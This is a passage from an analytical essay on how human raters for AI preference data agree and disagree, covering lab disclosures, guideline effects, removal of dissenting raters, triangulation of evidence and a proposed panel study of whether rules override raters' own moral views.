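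OpenAI screened its main labelers partly for agreement with its researchers, yet its two figures show that these labelers agreed with one another less often than labelers it hadn't tested. Ouyang and colleagues don't explain the difference. Labelers chosen for their sensitivity to harm may have noticed more things to disagree about, or the difference could come from the particular people or prompts. An outsider couldn't have told from the agreement rates which team was chosen more carefully.

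Ouyang and colleagues also split their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four of them, and tested how well the models predicted the fifth group's preferences. Accuracy fell only from 72.4% on the training groups to 69.6% on the fifth, so most of what a reward model learned from one set of labelers carried over to others from the same vendors. This is reassuring about style and usefulness but weak evidence about ethics, since so few of the prompts asked for a moral judgment.

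Anthropic's largest reward model, trained to predict the crowdworkers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. A model that learns from thousands of choices averages out individual slips, so here too some of the 37% disagreement was probably inconsistency rather than a settled difference in values. However, the researchers suspected that the sample was poor, because the model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

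Anthropic's released data also omits every comparison in which the worker chose the weakest available strength of preference. If a worker could barely decide between an honest response and a kind one, that comparison would be missing. The remaining data therefore makes workers look more certain than they were.

Companies have since disclosed much less about their annotators. *Decoding Alignment*, which covers documents from six model families up to September 2025, finds nothing further on how OpenAI chose annotators for GPT-4 and later models. Google wrote that it considers gender presentation, age and ethnicity for "certain" projects, but gave no figures. Meta reported that it collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2, but not how many people made them or who they were. The paper finds no information on how Alibaba selected annotators for its Qwen models.

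Meta's 2023 paper on Llama 2 reported a chance-corrected agreement score for its final human evaluation. The score ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 and was lower when the two models being compared were about equally good. Agreement can therefore fall when answers are closely matched, and it can rise when they differ only in polish.

In August 2025 OpenAI released a different kind of data from its "Collective alignment" project. More than 1,000 people around the world ranked answers to questions that involve values and explained their choices, and OpenAI compared the results with its Model Spec. These data are more informative about moral judgment than anything in the InstructGPT paper, but the participants were members of the public whom OpenAI consulted about its rules. Outsiders still don't know how often the people who rate answers for ChatGPT or Claude agree with one another.

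### Asking for a rule or an opinion

Röttger and colleagues gave the field its standard terms in "Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks" (2022). In prescriptive annotation, raters apply one set rule, and in descriptive annotation, they give their own view. Disagreement under a prescriptive design suggests that someone misread the rule or that the rule is unclear, while under a descriptive design it may be what the researcher wanted to find.

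Röttger and colleagues tested how instructions affect agreement by having 60 people label 200 Twitter posts for hate speech, in three groups of 20. The first group answered whether they personally felt a post was hateful, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.20. The second group used detailed guidelines to judge whether a post met the criteria for hate speech, and their kappa was 0.78. The third group answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition, and their kappa was 0.15.

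All three groups saw the same posts, so the detailed guidelines almost certainly caused the difference. The short definition given to the third group did not increase agreement. A rule such as "prefer truthful answers" is about as short. Raters given only that rule may fill in the rest with their own views, while a client reads their choices as applications of the rule.

Detailed instructions don't always work so well. Kunilovskaya and colleagues reproduce an example from Haber and colleagues (2023), who trained 14 annotators to find online attacks in 15,000 comments and told them to apply extensive guidelines, not their own beliefs. The three annotators who labeled each comment all agreed on only 49.4% of the comments, and kappa was 0.314. Two of the three, picked at random, would have matched on about 66% of comments, compared with about 51% by chance. The comments came in several languages,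 which may have made attacks harder to recognize. The term "prescriptive" describes what a project's designers wanted, and the raters may still have used their own judgment on much of the work.

Many commercial projects mix the two designs. Anthropic largely let its crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, but told them that "lying isn't helpful". On the dementia question, a worker would have had to weigh that rule against her own sense of kindness. Disagreement in data like this could come from the rule or from the workers' values, and the agreement rate can't separate the two.

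Suppose 60% of raters personally favor the kind lie. Two raters picked at random would agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). The lab then adds a rule against recommending deception, and 95% of raters choose the honest answer. Agreement rises to about 90% (0.95² + 0.05²), although no rater has changed their mind about the father. A researcher could measure this effect at little cost on an open panel by giving half the raters a published guideline that contains the rule and asking the other half for their own view.

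### What high agreement can hide

Raters may agree often because they share values or follow strict rules. They may also agree because they fear penalties, as many of those in the interviews did, and choose whatever they expect a reviewer to accept. Companies can also raise agreement by dropping the raters or ratings that disagree. The finished data could look the same in all four cases.

| Source of agreement | What would happen on the dementia question | What would help to identify it |
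|---|---|---|
| Shared values | Raters independently prefer the same answer | They still agree when a researcher asks for their own view |
| A strict rule | Raters apply the lab's view | Agreement falls without the guideline |
| Penalties | Raters choose what reviewers accept | The same raters disagree more in a private, paid test |
| Removal of dissent | The company deletes ratings or drops raters | The original ratings and a record of who left |

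Removing the ratings that differ most from the others can greatly raise agreement scores. Suppose five people each toss a coin to choose between A and B, and the company keeps the three most similar votes. At least three of the five votes must match, so the remaining votes will agree perfectly on every item and kappa will be 1, even though no one read the answers. NVIDIA used a similar filter on its 2025 data. Its effect is weaker because random votes on a six-step scale wouldn't always match, but an agreement score calculated after filtering still partly reflects the filtering rather than the raters' agreement.

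Removing raters who disagree raises agreement more slowly. If seven of ten raters favor honesty and three favor the kind lie, 24 of the 45 possible pairs of raters agree, or 53%. If two of the three dissenters are removed for failing a test that counts the kind lie as an error, 21 of the remaining 28 pairs agree, or 75%. A manager might take the increase as proof that training was working.

Dropping raters can also change the verdict, as it did for almost a fifth of the prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues studied. A reader who saw only the cleaned data would not know that the verdicts depended on which raters were kept, or what the dropped raters thought.

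For an outsider, the most informative figure is often a change in agreement. If agreement rises from 60% to 90% in the week after a new rule, with the same raters and similar questions, the rule probably caused the rise, but if a third of the raters had just left, their departure may explain it instead. Labs and vendors have the records needed to distinguish these cases, but researchers almost never have them.

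### What research papers leave out

Academic studies often omit details a reader would need to check them. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to extract information on 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. In 79.9% of cases, the model matched the labels that people had agreed on by discussion, about as often as two human coders matched each other. The table gives the share of tasks for which a paper reported each detail.

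| Detail | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether annotators received pay | 37.5% | 63.3% |
| Released guidelines | 20.1% | 39.8% |
| Annotator training | 12.9% | 21.0% |
| Gender | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Age | 0.8% | 7.3% |
| Country of origin | 0.5% | 2.9% |
| Political orientation | 0.1% | 0.7% |

Reporting has improved, but from a very low base. The true rates may be even lower, because the researchers searched for papers that mention annotation in the title or abstract, and such papers may describe it more fully. But many of the tasks had no moral content, and there is little reason to report annotators' politics in a paper on grammar. Papers on subjective and social topics, such as hate speech and bias, reported annotators' demographics somewhat more often, but their overall reporting was not systematically better.

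The omissions limit what comparisons between studies can show. Suppose one paper reports a kappa of 0.3 on insults and another reports 0.7. The second team may have had clearer cases, or it may have trained its annotators for a week and paid them only for answers that matched the majority. If neither paper describes pay or training, a reader can't tell. The documentation format that uses DICES as an example already provides a standard place for some of the missing information, with a machine-readable field for annotators' demographics.

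Most researchers also discard the disagreement. Among the 1,901 tasks from 2022 to 2025, Kunilovskaya and colleagues found 11 in which researchers kept the spread of labels as the final result and 228 in which they used a majority vote. Anyone who later wanted to study the minority view on a moral question would need the individual labels, which the team may not have saved.

### The same choice for different reasons

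Even data with every label, rater and instruction would leave out why people chose as they did. Two raters might both pick the kind lie for the father with dementia, but for different reasons. One thinks that sparing someone pain can justify a lie. The other thinks that people are normally owed the truth, but that telling this man achieves nothing because he can't retain it. They agree completely on this item, and a multilevel model would estimate the same leaning for both.

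A researcher could separate them by choosing better questions. She might add a question from a son who wants to hide a terminal diagnosis from his father, whose mind is clear. The first rater may favor hiding it, and the second should favor telling the father. Over 20 or 30 such pairs, each built so that two principles lead to different answers, a rater's choices would begin to show which principle the rater was following.

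This takes more work than computing kappa on whatever pairs a chatbot produces, and it tests only the principles the researcher thought of beforehand. A rater who picked the kind lie because the honest answer reminded her of a cruel nurse would fit neither pattern. She would look inconsistent in the data, and a researcher would have to ask her to learn the reason.

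## How to combine the evidence without counting it twice

An interview could explain why the rater who remembered a cruel nurse chose the kind lie, but not how often that memory affected her ratings. Social scientists use the term "triangulation" for testing one claim with several kinds of evidence, and they have argued for decades about what it can prove.

The idea spread largely through the sociologist Norman Denzin, who argued in *The Research Act* (1970) that no single method, theory or observer can capture everything that matters about a subject. For example, interviews depend on what people remember and will admit, and a log of choices doesn't show why people made them. Denzin reasoned that a hypothesis deserves more trust if it survives tests by methods with different weaknesses. He called this "playing each method off against the other" in a later edition, quoted in Kelle's *Sociological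 Explanations between Micro and Macro* (2001).

Denzin's (2015) encyclopedia entry *Triangulation* says that a researcher can vary data, investigators and theories as well as methods. For the question about the father with dementia, a researcher could compare ratings from different weeks or cities, or have two colleagues read the same interview separately. She could also apply two theories to the same event by asking whether a rater who switched to the honest answer was afraid of her reviewer or persuaded by him.

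### Whether the methods describe the same thing

The word "triangulation" comes from surveying. A surveyor who knows the distance between two towers, and measures the angle to a hilltop from each, can calculate how far away the hilltop is. Kelle points out that the surveyor can't use these measurements to check one another. If one angle is wrong, the whole triangle is wrong, and the surveyor can't correct it from the other two measurements. Two witnesses to a burglary, by contrast, can each confirm or contradict the other.

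Kelle concludes that results can validate each other only if they concern the same phenomenon. Evidence about rating often fails this test. If a guideline permits white lies in rare cases and a rater says that reviewers reject them all, both sources may be right, because the guideline shows what raters are told to do and the rater is describing how their work is corrected. A researcher who treated the two as rival accounts of "the rule" would throw out good evidence.

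Some critics go further. David Silverman argued that every social action is unique, so nobody can observe the same one twice. Nigel and Jane Fielding warned that combining methods can increase error if researchers wrongly assume that their data share a common framework. Denzin came to accept much of this. By 2015 he saw triangulation as an alternative to validation, expected different methods to produce findings that disagree, and held that objective reality "will never be captured".

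That attitude is sensible for a question that may have many answers, such as what rating means to the people who do it. It goes too far for the question of whether a rater chose the honest answer while believing that the kind lie was better. Unless she had no view to begin with, she either did this or didn't, even if only she knows.

The word "triangulated" in a paper proves little by itself. In *Triangulation and Integration*, Moran-Ellis, Alexander and colleagues (2006) separate what researchers do with several methods from what they claim as a result. Some researchers claim that agreement between methods makes a finding more accurate, while others claim only that each method reveals another side of the subject. Some just mean that they used more than one method.

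Methods that disagree can be more useful than methods that agree. Kelle describes a study of how university graduates found work in East Germany, where the state officially assigned them to jobs. In a survey, around 60% of those who had graduated under communism named the state's allocation office as their source of information about jobs, while only 17% named personal contacts and 18% named the factories. These answers suggested that the state's system had worked as planned, but in interviews graduates explained that they had often found an employer first. The employer then added the job to the office's list of vacancies, and the office assigned them to it.

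The survey was still useful after the interviews. Fielding and Schreier (2001), in *Introduction*, an overview of research that combines methods, argue that without the survey, nobody would have known that the graduates' stories contradicted the official picture. They also worry that the interviewers might have found a few unusually resourceful people. They propose another survey to ask each graduate exactly how they first heard of the job.

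The same sequence would work for raters. If 95% of a project's ratings favor honesty but several raters say they privately disagree, the researcher should ask a larger group of raters what they would have chosen if nobody had been checking. Their answers would explain both findings, so she shouldn't average the two or choose between them.

### Counting origins instead of reports

Agreement between sources is worth less if they share an origin. The effect is easiest to see with odds. To update the odds that a claim is true, multiply them by the strength of each new report:

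new odds = old odds × P(report if the claim is true) / P(report if the claim is false)

A researcher starts at even odds, or 1 to 1, on the claim that a vendor's reviewers reject every white lie. A rater then reports one such rejection. If the chance of hearing this report is 80% when the claim is true and 20% when it is false, the report multiplies the odds by four, to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. A second rater, who worked in another office and has never met the first, gives a report of the same strength. This multiplies the odds by four again, to 16 to 1, or about 94%.

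If the evidence is two news articles about one leaked file instead of two raters, the first article moves the odds to 4 to 1. The second reporter would have described the file the same way whether or not it reflected what reviewers did, so the second article leaves the odds at 4 to 1. A reader who counted five such articles as independent would multiply the odds by 4 each time, reach 1,024 to 1, and feel almost certain because of a single file that may have been a draft.

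Many cases lie in between. The second reporter might also call a rater, who confirms the rule. The call adds little if that rater supplied the file, but it could add as much as a new report if she doesn't know the person who did. When sources are anonymous, readers often can't tell whether they are separate people. If three reports each quote an unnamed rater with the same complaint, and each quote is worth 4 to 1 by itself, together they would be worth 64 to 1 if the raters are three people but still 4 to 1 if one person spoke to all three reporters, so an honest summary would give both figures.

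Separate people can also share an error. Ten raters from one support group may all repeat something one member posted, or may all have joined because a reviewer treated them badly. Fielding and Schreier warn that combining methods with the same weakness only multiplies error, and they quote the biologist Richard Levins: "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Agreement between sources justifies more confidence when they would be wrong for different reasons.

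Many public reports about rating share a source. Several outlets described the list of websites for workers on Anthropic's models, but all relied on one spreadsheet. Anthropic's reply was separate evidence, because the company had good reason to deny the list if it could. The reply supports the claim that a vendor made the list, but not that raters obeyed it. The Nation and the union may share informants, so their matching reports of GlobalLogic's 97% accuracy target should count for more than one report but less than two independent ones.

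Academic studies overlap as well. Two of the best-known studies of data workers almost certainly include the same company in Buenos Aires. Academics also tend to recruit through introductions, which Scheuerman found worked best for technology workers, so two teams with the same contact may interview the same circle. Some of his participants withdrew because of a new controversy at their company, and such a controversy could silence the same people in every study under way at the time.

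To avoid counting evidence twice, a researcher can list, for each report, who saw the event, which document the report relies on, and how the reporter or academic found that person. Reports with the same entry count as one. In her own interviews, she can ask raters, without asking for names, whether they saw something happen or heard about it, and whether they have already told a journalist or a union.

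### One claim against two rivals

Even independent evidence is useful only if it would look different if the claim were false. For example, the claim that raters set aside their own moral view when the guideline conflicts with it has two serious alternative explanations: raters may already agree with the rule, or the company may remove those who disagree. The table shows what a researcher would expect to find in each case on a project whose guideline forbids recommending deception.

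| Evidence | Raters set their view aside | Raters already agree | The company removes dissenters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | The rule, perhaps with advice to ignore personal opinions | The rule, perhaps stated briefly | The rule, perhaps with a pass mark for test items |
| Testimony | Current raters recall choosing against their own view | Raters call the rule common sense and recall few conflicts | Current raters recall few conflicts, but former raters recall losing work after disagreeing |
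| Fieldwork | Raters hesitate, check the guideline, switch answers and complain to colleagues | Raters choose quickly without checking | Those who remain choose quickly, and others disappear over the weeks |
| Disagreement data | The same raters change their choices when the rule arrives | Agreement is high before and after the rule | Agreement rises because dissenters' ratings stop |

The guideline hardly helps, because the rule appears in all three columns. Surge warns that a rater who disagrees with an "unsafe" verdict may be misreading the rules. This warning fits the claim well, but a company that planned to drop such raters could have written it too, so the likelihood ratio between the claim and that rival explanation is close to 1 to 1.

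Interviews with current raters can't distinguish between the two rival explanations. If a vendor has dropped everyone who preferred the kind lie, the remaining raters will sincerely say that the rule is common sense, so the researcher has to find people who left. Such filtering is plausible. Harvey and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which annotation managers treated low agreement as error and responded by rejecting large numbers of annotators and refusing to pay them.

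An invented project with 100 raters helps show which observations matter. In it, 95% of the final choices favor the honest answer, and the table gives four ways that could produce this figure. The image vendor in Buenos Aires suggested the last one, in which correction changes a rater's mind.

| Explanation | Honest choices before the rule | Raters who remain | Honest choices after the rule | Honest choices when those who remain answer privately |
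|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters set their view aside | 40% | 100 | 95% | 40% |
| Raters already agree | 95% | 100 | 95% | 95% |
| The company removes dissenters | 40% | 42 | 95% | 95% |
| The rule changes raters' minds | 40% | 100 | 95% | 95% |

In the removal case, 60 of 100 raters prefer the kind lie, and the company drops 58 of those 60. Of the 42 raters left, 40 (95%) prefer honesty.

A private test distinguishes the claim from the other three explanations, because only raters who have set their view aside go back to it when nobody is checking. The share of honest choices before the rule identifies raters who already agreed. The number of raters who remain then distinguishes removal from persuasion. A researcher therefore needs all three figures to know which explanation is right.

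Real projects probably mix these explanations. If 30 of the 60 dissenters complied, 26 left and 4 held out, 70 of the remaining 74 raters would choose honesty, again 95%. In private, only 40 of the 74, or 54%, would choose it. The gap between the public and private figures is the share of remaining raters who set their own views aside. Here it is about 41 percentage points, compared with 55 in the first row of the table, where nobody left.

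Public evidence shows that some raters set their views aside. Gonzalo, the Venezuelan worker, said he did hate-speech work using an interpretation he didn't share because the client would otherwise mark him wrong. A GlobalLogic worker on Google's projects said she chose whichever answer fitted the guidelines better. The two worked for different companies on different kinds of task, so their accounts are probably independent, although she didn't mention a moral conflict. Röttger's hate-speech experiment shows that detailed guidelines can produce high agreement even when nobody loses work for dissenting. But he didn't also ask the participants who had the guidelines for their personal opinions, so he couldn't tell how many disagreed with the rule.

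No public evidence shows that raters usually set their views aside. Showing this would require the figures in the table for a real project, and no frontier lab has published them. Interviews can't show how often raters do it, since most of the workers Equidem approached in Kenya and Colombia refused to talk. Evidence from the image vendors can't either, because many of the judgments there had little to do with right and wrong.

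### Studies that collect choices and reasons together

Some researchers avoid part of this problem by asking the same people for both a rating and a reason. The best recent example is *Just a Strange Pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025), which studied how 637 people judged the safety of AI-generated images. The team recruited them through the survey platform Prolific, across 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity. Each person saw about 50 images with the prompts that had produced them, from a set of 1,000 image-prompt pairs whose prompts other people had designed to provoke harmful pictures. Participants rated how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought others would find it, and could add a comment.

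The comments showed that the same rating could mean different things. Some people judged the prompt as well as the picture, although the instructions told them to prioritize the picture. One wrote that "the image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is". Others treated technical flaws as signs of harm. One person described a badly drawn face as just "a bit of a distorted face", while another took the distortion in a different image to be "indicative of pain". Without the comments, a researcher might have attributed a high harm score for that second image to moral sensitivity, when the rater had seen pain in what was probably a glitch.

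People also judged an image more harmful to others than to themselves. On a scale from 0 to 4, men's average ratings were 0.77 for themselves and 1.13 for others, and women's were 0.98 and 1.21. When a guideline says only to judge whether an answer "is harmful", raters have to decide whether that means harmful to themselves or to others. Two raters with identical values could then disagree because one was thinking of herself and the other of a stranger.

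Wang and colleagues tested whether the difference between men and women arose because women reacted more strongly to images about their own sex. They removed 350 images that were sexual or related to gender and repeated the comparison. The difference hardly changed, so this rival explanation is probably wrong, which reading the comments alone could not have shown.

The moral analysis is less reliable. The team used the language model GPT-4o to look for moral themes, and it detected one in 24.4% of the comments and 7.0% of the prompts. In a test on Reddit posts that trained people had labeled, the model found only 42% of the posts about care and 20% of those about purity, a theme related to disgust. Of the posts it labeled as being about purity, 69% were not. Comments with these two themes were associated with slightly lower agreement between raters, but human readers need to check the finding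 about purity.

The comments also come from an uneven sample. They accompany only 16.8% of the ratings, and 213 people, a third of the total, never left one. Ninety people left more than 20 each, so they wrote at least 1,890 of the 5,372 comments, or 35%. Participants who commented less or not at all may have reasoned the same way, or may have thought much less about the images.

The abstract of *Just a Strange Pic* states that guidelines influence which images people flag and how they justify it. That may well be true, but the study didn't compare people who had different guidelines. Treating it as separate support for the findings from Google's DIVE dataset would also probably count the same ratings twice, since both used images from 1,000 prompts and recruited people across the same kinds of groups.

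Wang and colleagues cite a related approach from Weidinger and colleagues (2024), in which every rater must justify their safety rating in writing. When raters disagree, an arbitrator reads the justifications and decides the final label. This solves the problem of missing comments and gives raters in the minority a chance to persuade the arbitrator. But if a project keeps only the arbitrator's label, a later researcher will again find a single verdict with no record of the disagreement.

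People also don't always know what influenced them, so the reasons they give can be incomplete. Kelle describes a German study of women who had trained for an occupation shortly after the Second World War. In interviews, the women and their husbands attributed decisions about returning to work to discussions within the marriage. Nobody mentioned the occupation the woman had trained for, but statistics showed that it strongly affected her career. When the researchers reread the interviews, they noticed that many of the discussions had started with a job offer, which women in some occupations were more likely to receive.

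According to Kelle, the omission occurs because people rarely compare their own situation with one they have never been in. Similarly, a rater who has worked under only one guideline may sincerely say that she chose the honest answer because honesty matters, without realizing that she would have chosen differently under another guideline. A researcher has to vary the guideline to detect its effect on her choice.

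### A study that outsiders could run

An outside researcher could do this with an open panel, a guideline that is already public, and interviews with former raters. Surge's rule that raters should prefer a short disclaimer to any medical advice would work because it gives a definite answer that many people would dislike. The researcher would need only the reported rule, not a copy of the document. She could add it to NVIDIA's published guideline for HelpSteer3, after deleting the instruction to skip medical questions, so that participants would see it among ordinary rules about accuracy and style.

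She would then write 24 pairs of answers. In 12, a relative asks for help with a sick person, and one answer gives careful practical advice while the other briefly recommends seeing a doctor. One of the relatives could be the daughter of the man with dementia. The other 12 pairs would not involve medicine, to check that the rule changes only the choices it covers.

The study would need about 600 people and three sessions, a week apart:

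1. Everyone chooses between the answers according to their own view.
2. The researcher randomly divides the participants into three groups of 200, and they judge the same pairs again. One group gets the guideline without the medical rule. Another gets the guideline with the rule. The last gets the rule too, and a bonus for each choice that a reviewer accepts.
3. Everyone gives their own view once more, for fixed pay and with a promise that nobody will check their choices against the rule.

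At half an hour per session and $15 an hour, the participants' pay would come to $13,500, before the platform's fees.

The first session measures how many people already agree with the rule. The worked claim concerns the cases where someone first preferred the practical advice. Suppose that in the second session, people without the rule switch to the disclaimer in 12% of these cases, and people with the rule switch in 70%. Because people are inconsistent, some of those switches would have happened without the rule, so the rule accounts for only the difference of 58 percentage points.

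This kind of repeated rating is rare. Harvey and colleagues cite a finding that, of more than 80,000 papers in a large archive of language research, only 56 report measuring whether annotators agree with themselves over time. Repeated rating is especially useful for moral questions, because someone who gives the same minority answer twice probably means it.

In the third session, the private test, people who had only set their views aside should go back to the practical advice. The group with the bonus would show how much a small financial incentive adds to the instruction's effect.

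The researcher wouldn't remove anyone for disagreeing, so removal couldn't explain the result. Some participants might still leave, and she should count those who do. If 30 people quit the group with the rule and 10 quit the group without it, some objectors probably left rather than comply.

In each session, participants would also have to explain their choices on six randomly selected pairs, so that the study doesn't rely on people who like to comment. Two readers who don't know which group each participant was in would sort the reasons into types, such as the rule, the patient's interests, or what a reviewer would accept. The reasons are much more informative when compared across the randomly assigned groups. If people with the rule often write that only a doctor should answer such questions, and people without it hardly ever do, those with the rule probably got this belief from it and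 now regard the belief as their own.

Panel members have never depended on a vendor for their income, so the researcher should also interview perhaps 30 former raters about the same 12 medical pairs. She would ask, in varying order, which answer they prefer, which they would have chosen at work, and what they think a reviewer would have done. A broad NDA might cover a rater's working habits even though the pairs are invented, so she should get legal advice on the questions.

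To keep the interviews independent, the researcher should recruit through several unconnected routes, such as a union, a training center and a freelancing site, and limit how many people come from each. The interviewer shouldn't see the panel's results beforehand, because she may then interpret answers to fit what she expects.

She should write down in advance what each combination of results would mean. If the panel follows the rule in 70% of conflicts and former raters say they would have followed it in nearly all of them, penalties at work may explain the difference, or people who dislike following such rules may not last long as raters. The interviewer could ask former raters whether their choices changed after a rejection and whether they knew anyone who had left over a disagreement. If former raters instead say they usually followed their own view, she should ask for specific cases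 before concluding that either group is wrong.

Such a study could show whether a real company's rule can make people choose against their own moral view, roughly how often it does so on a panel, and whether former raters recognize the experience. It could not show how a lab's reviewers behave, because the researcher would have invented the reviewer and a lost bonus is a milder penalty than a closed account. It also could not show how many raters a vendor drops for disagreeing, because only the vendor has those records. A lab could answer that without publishing any prompts, by releasing the number of raters before and after a rule changed and the share of their choices that reviewers overturned.

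The researcher could study how companies use ratings in training only by imitating the process. She might train two small reward models, one on the choices of people given the medical rule and one on the choices of people without it, then compare how they score new answers to worried relatives. This would show how a rule like Surge's could affect a model trained on the ratings, but not whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had ever trained a model on ratings from people who followed such a rule.
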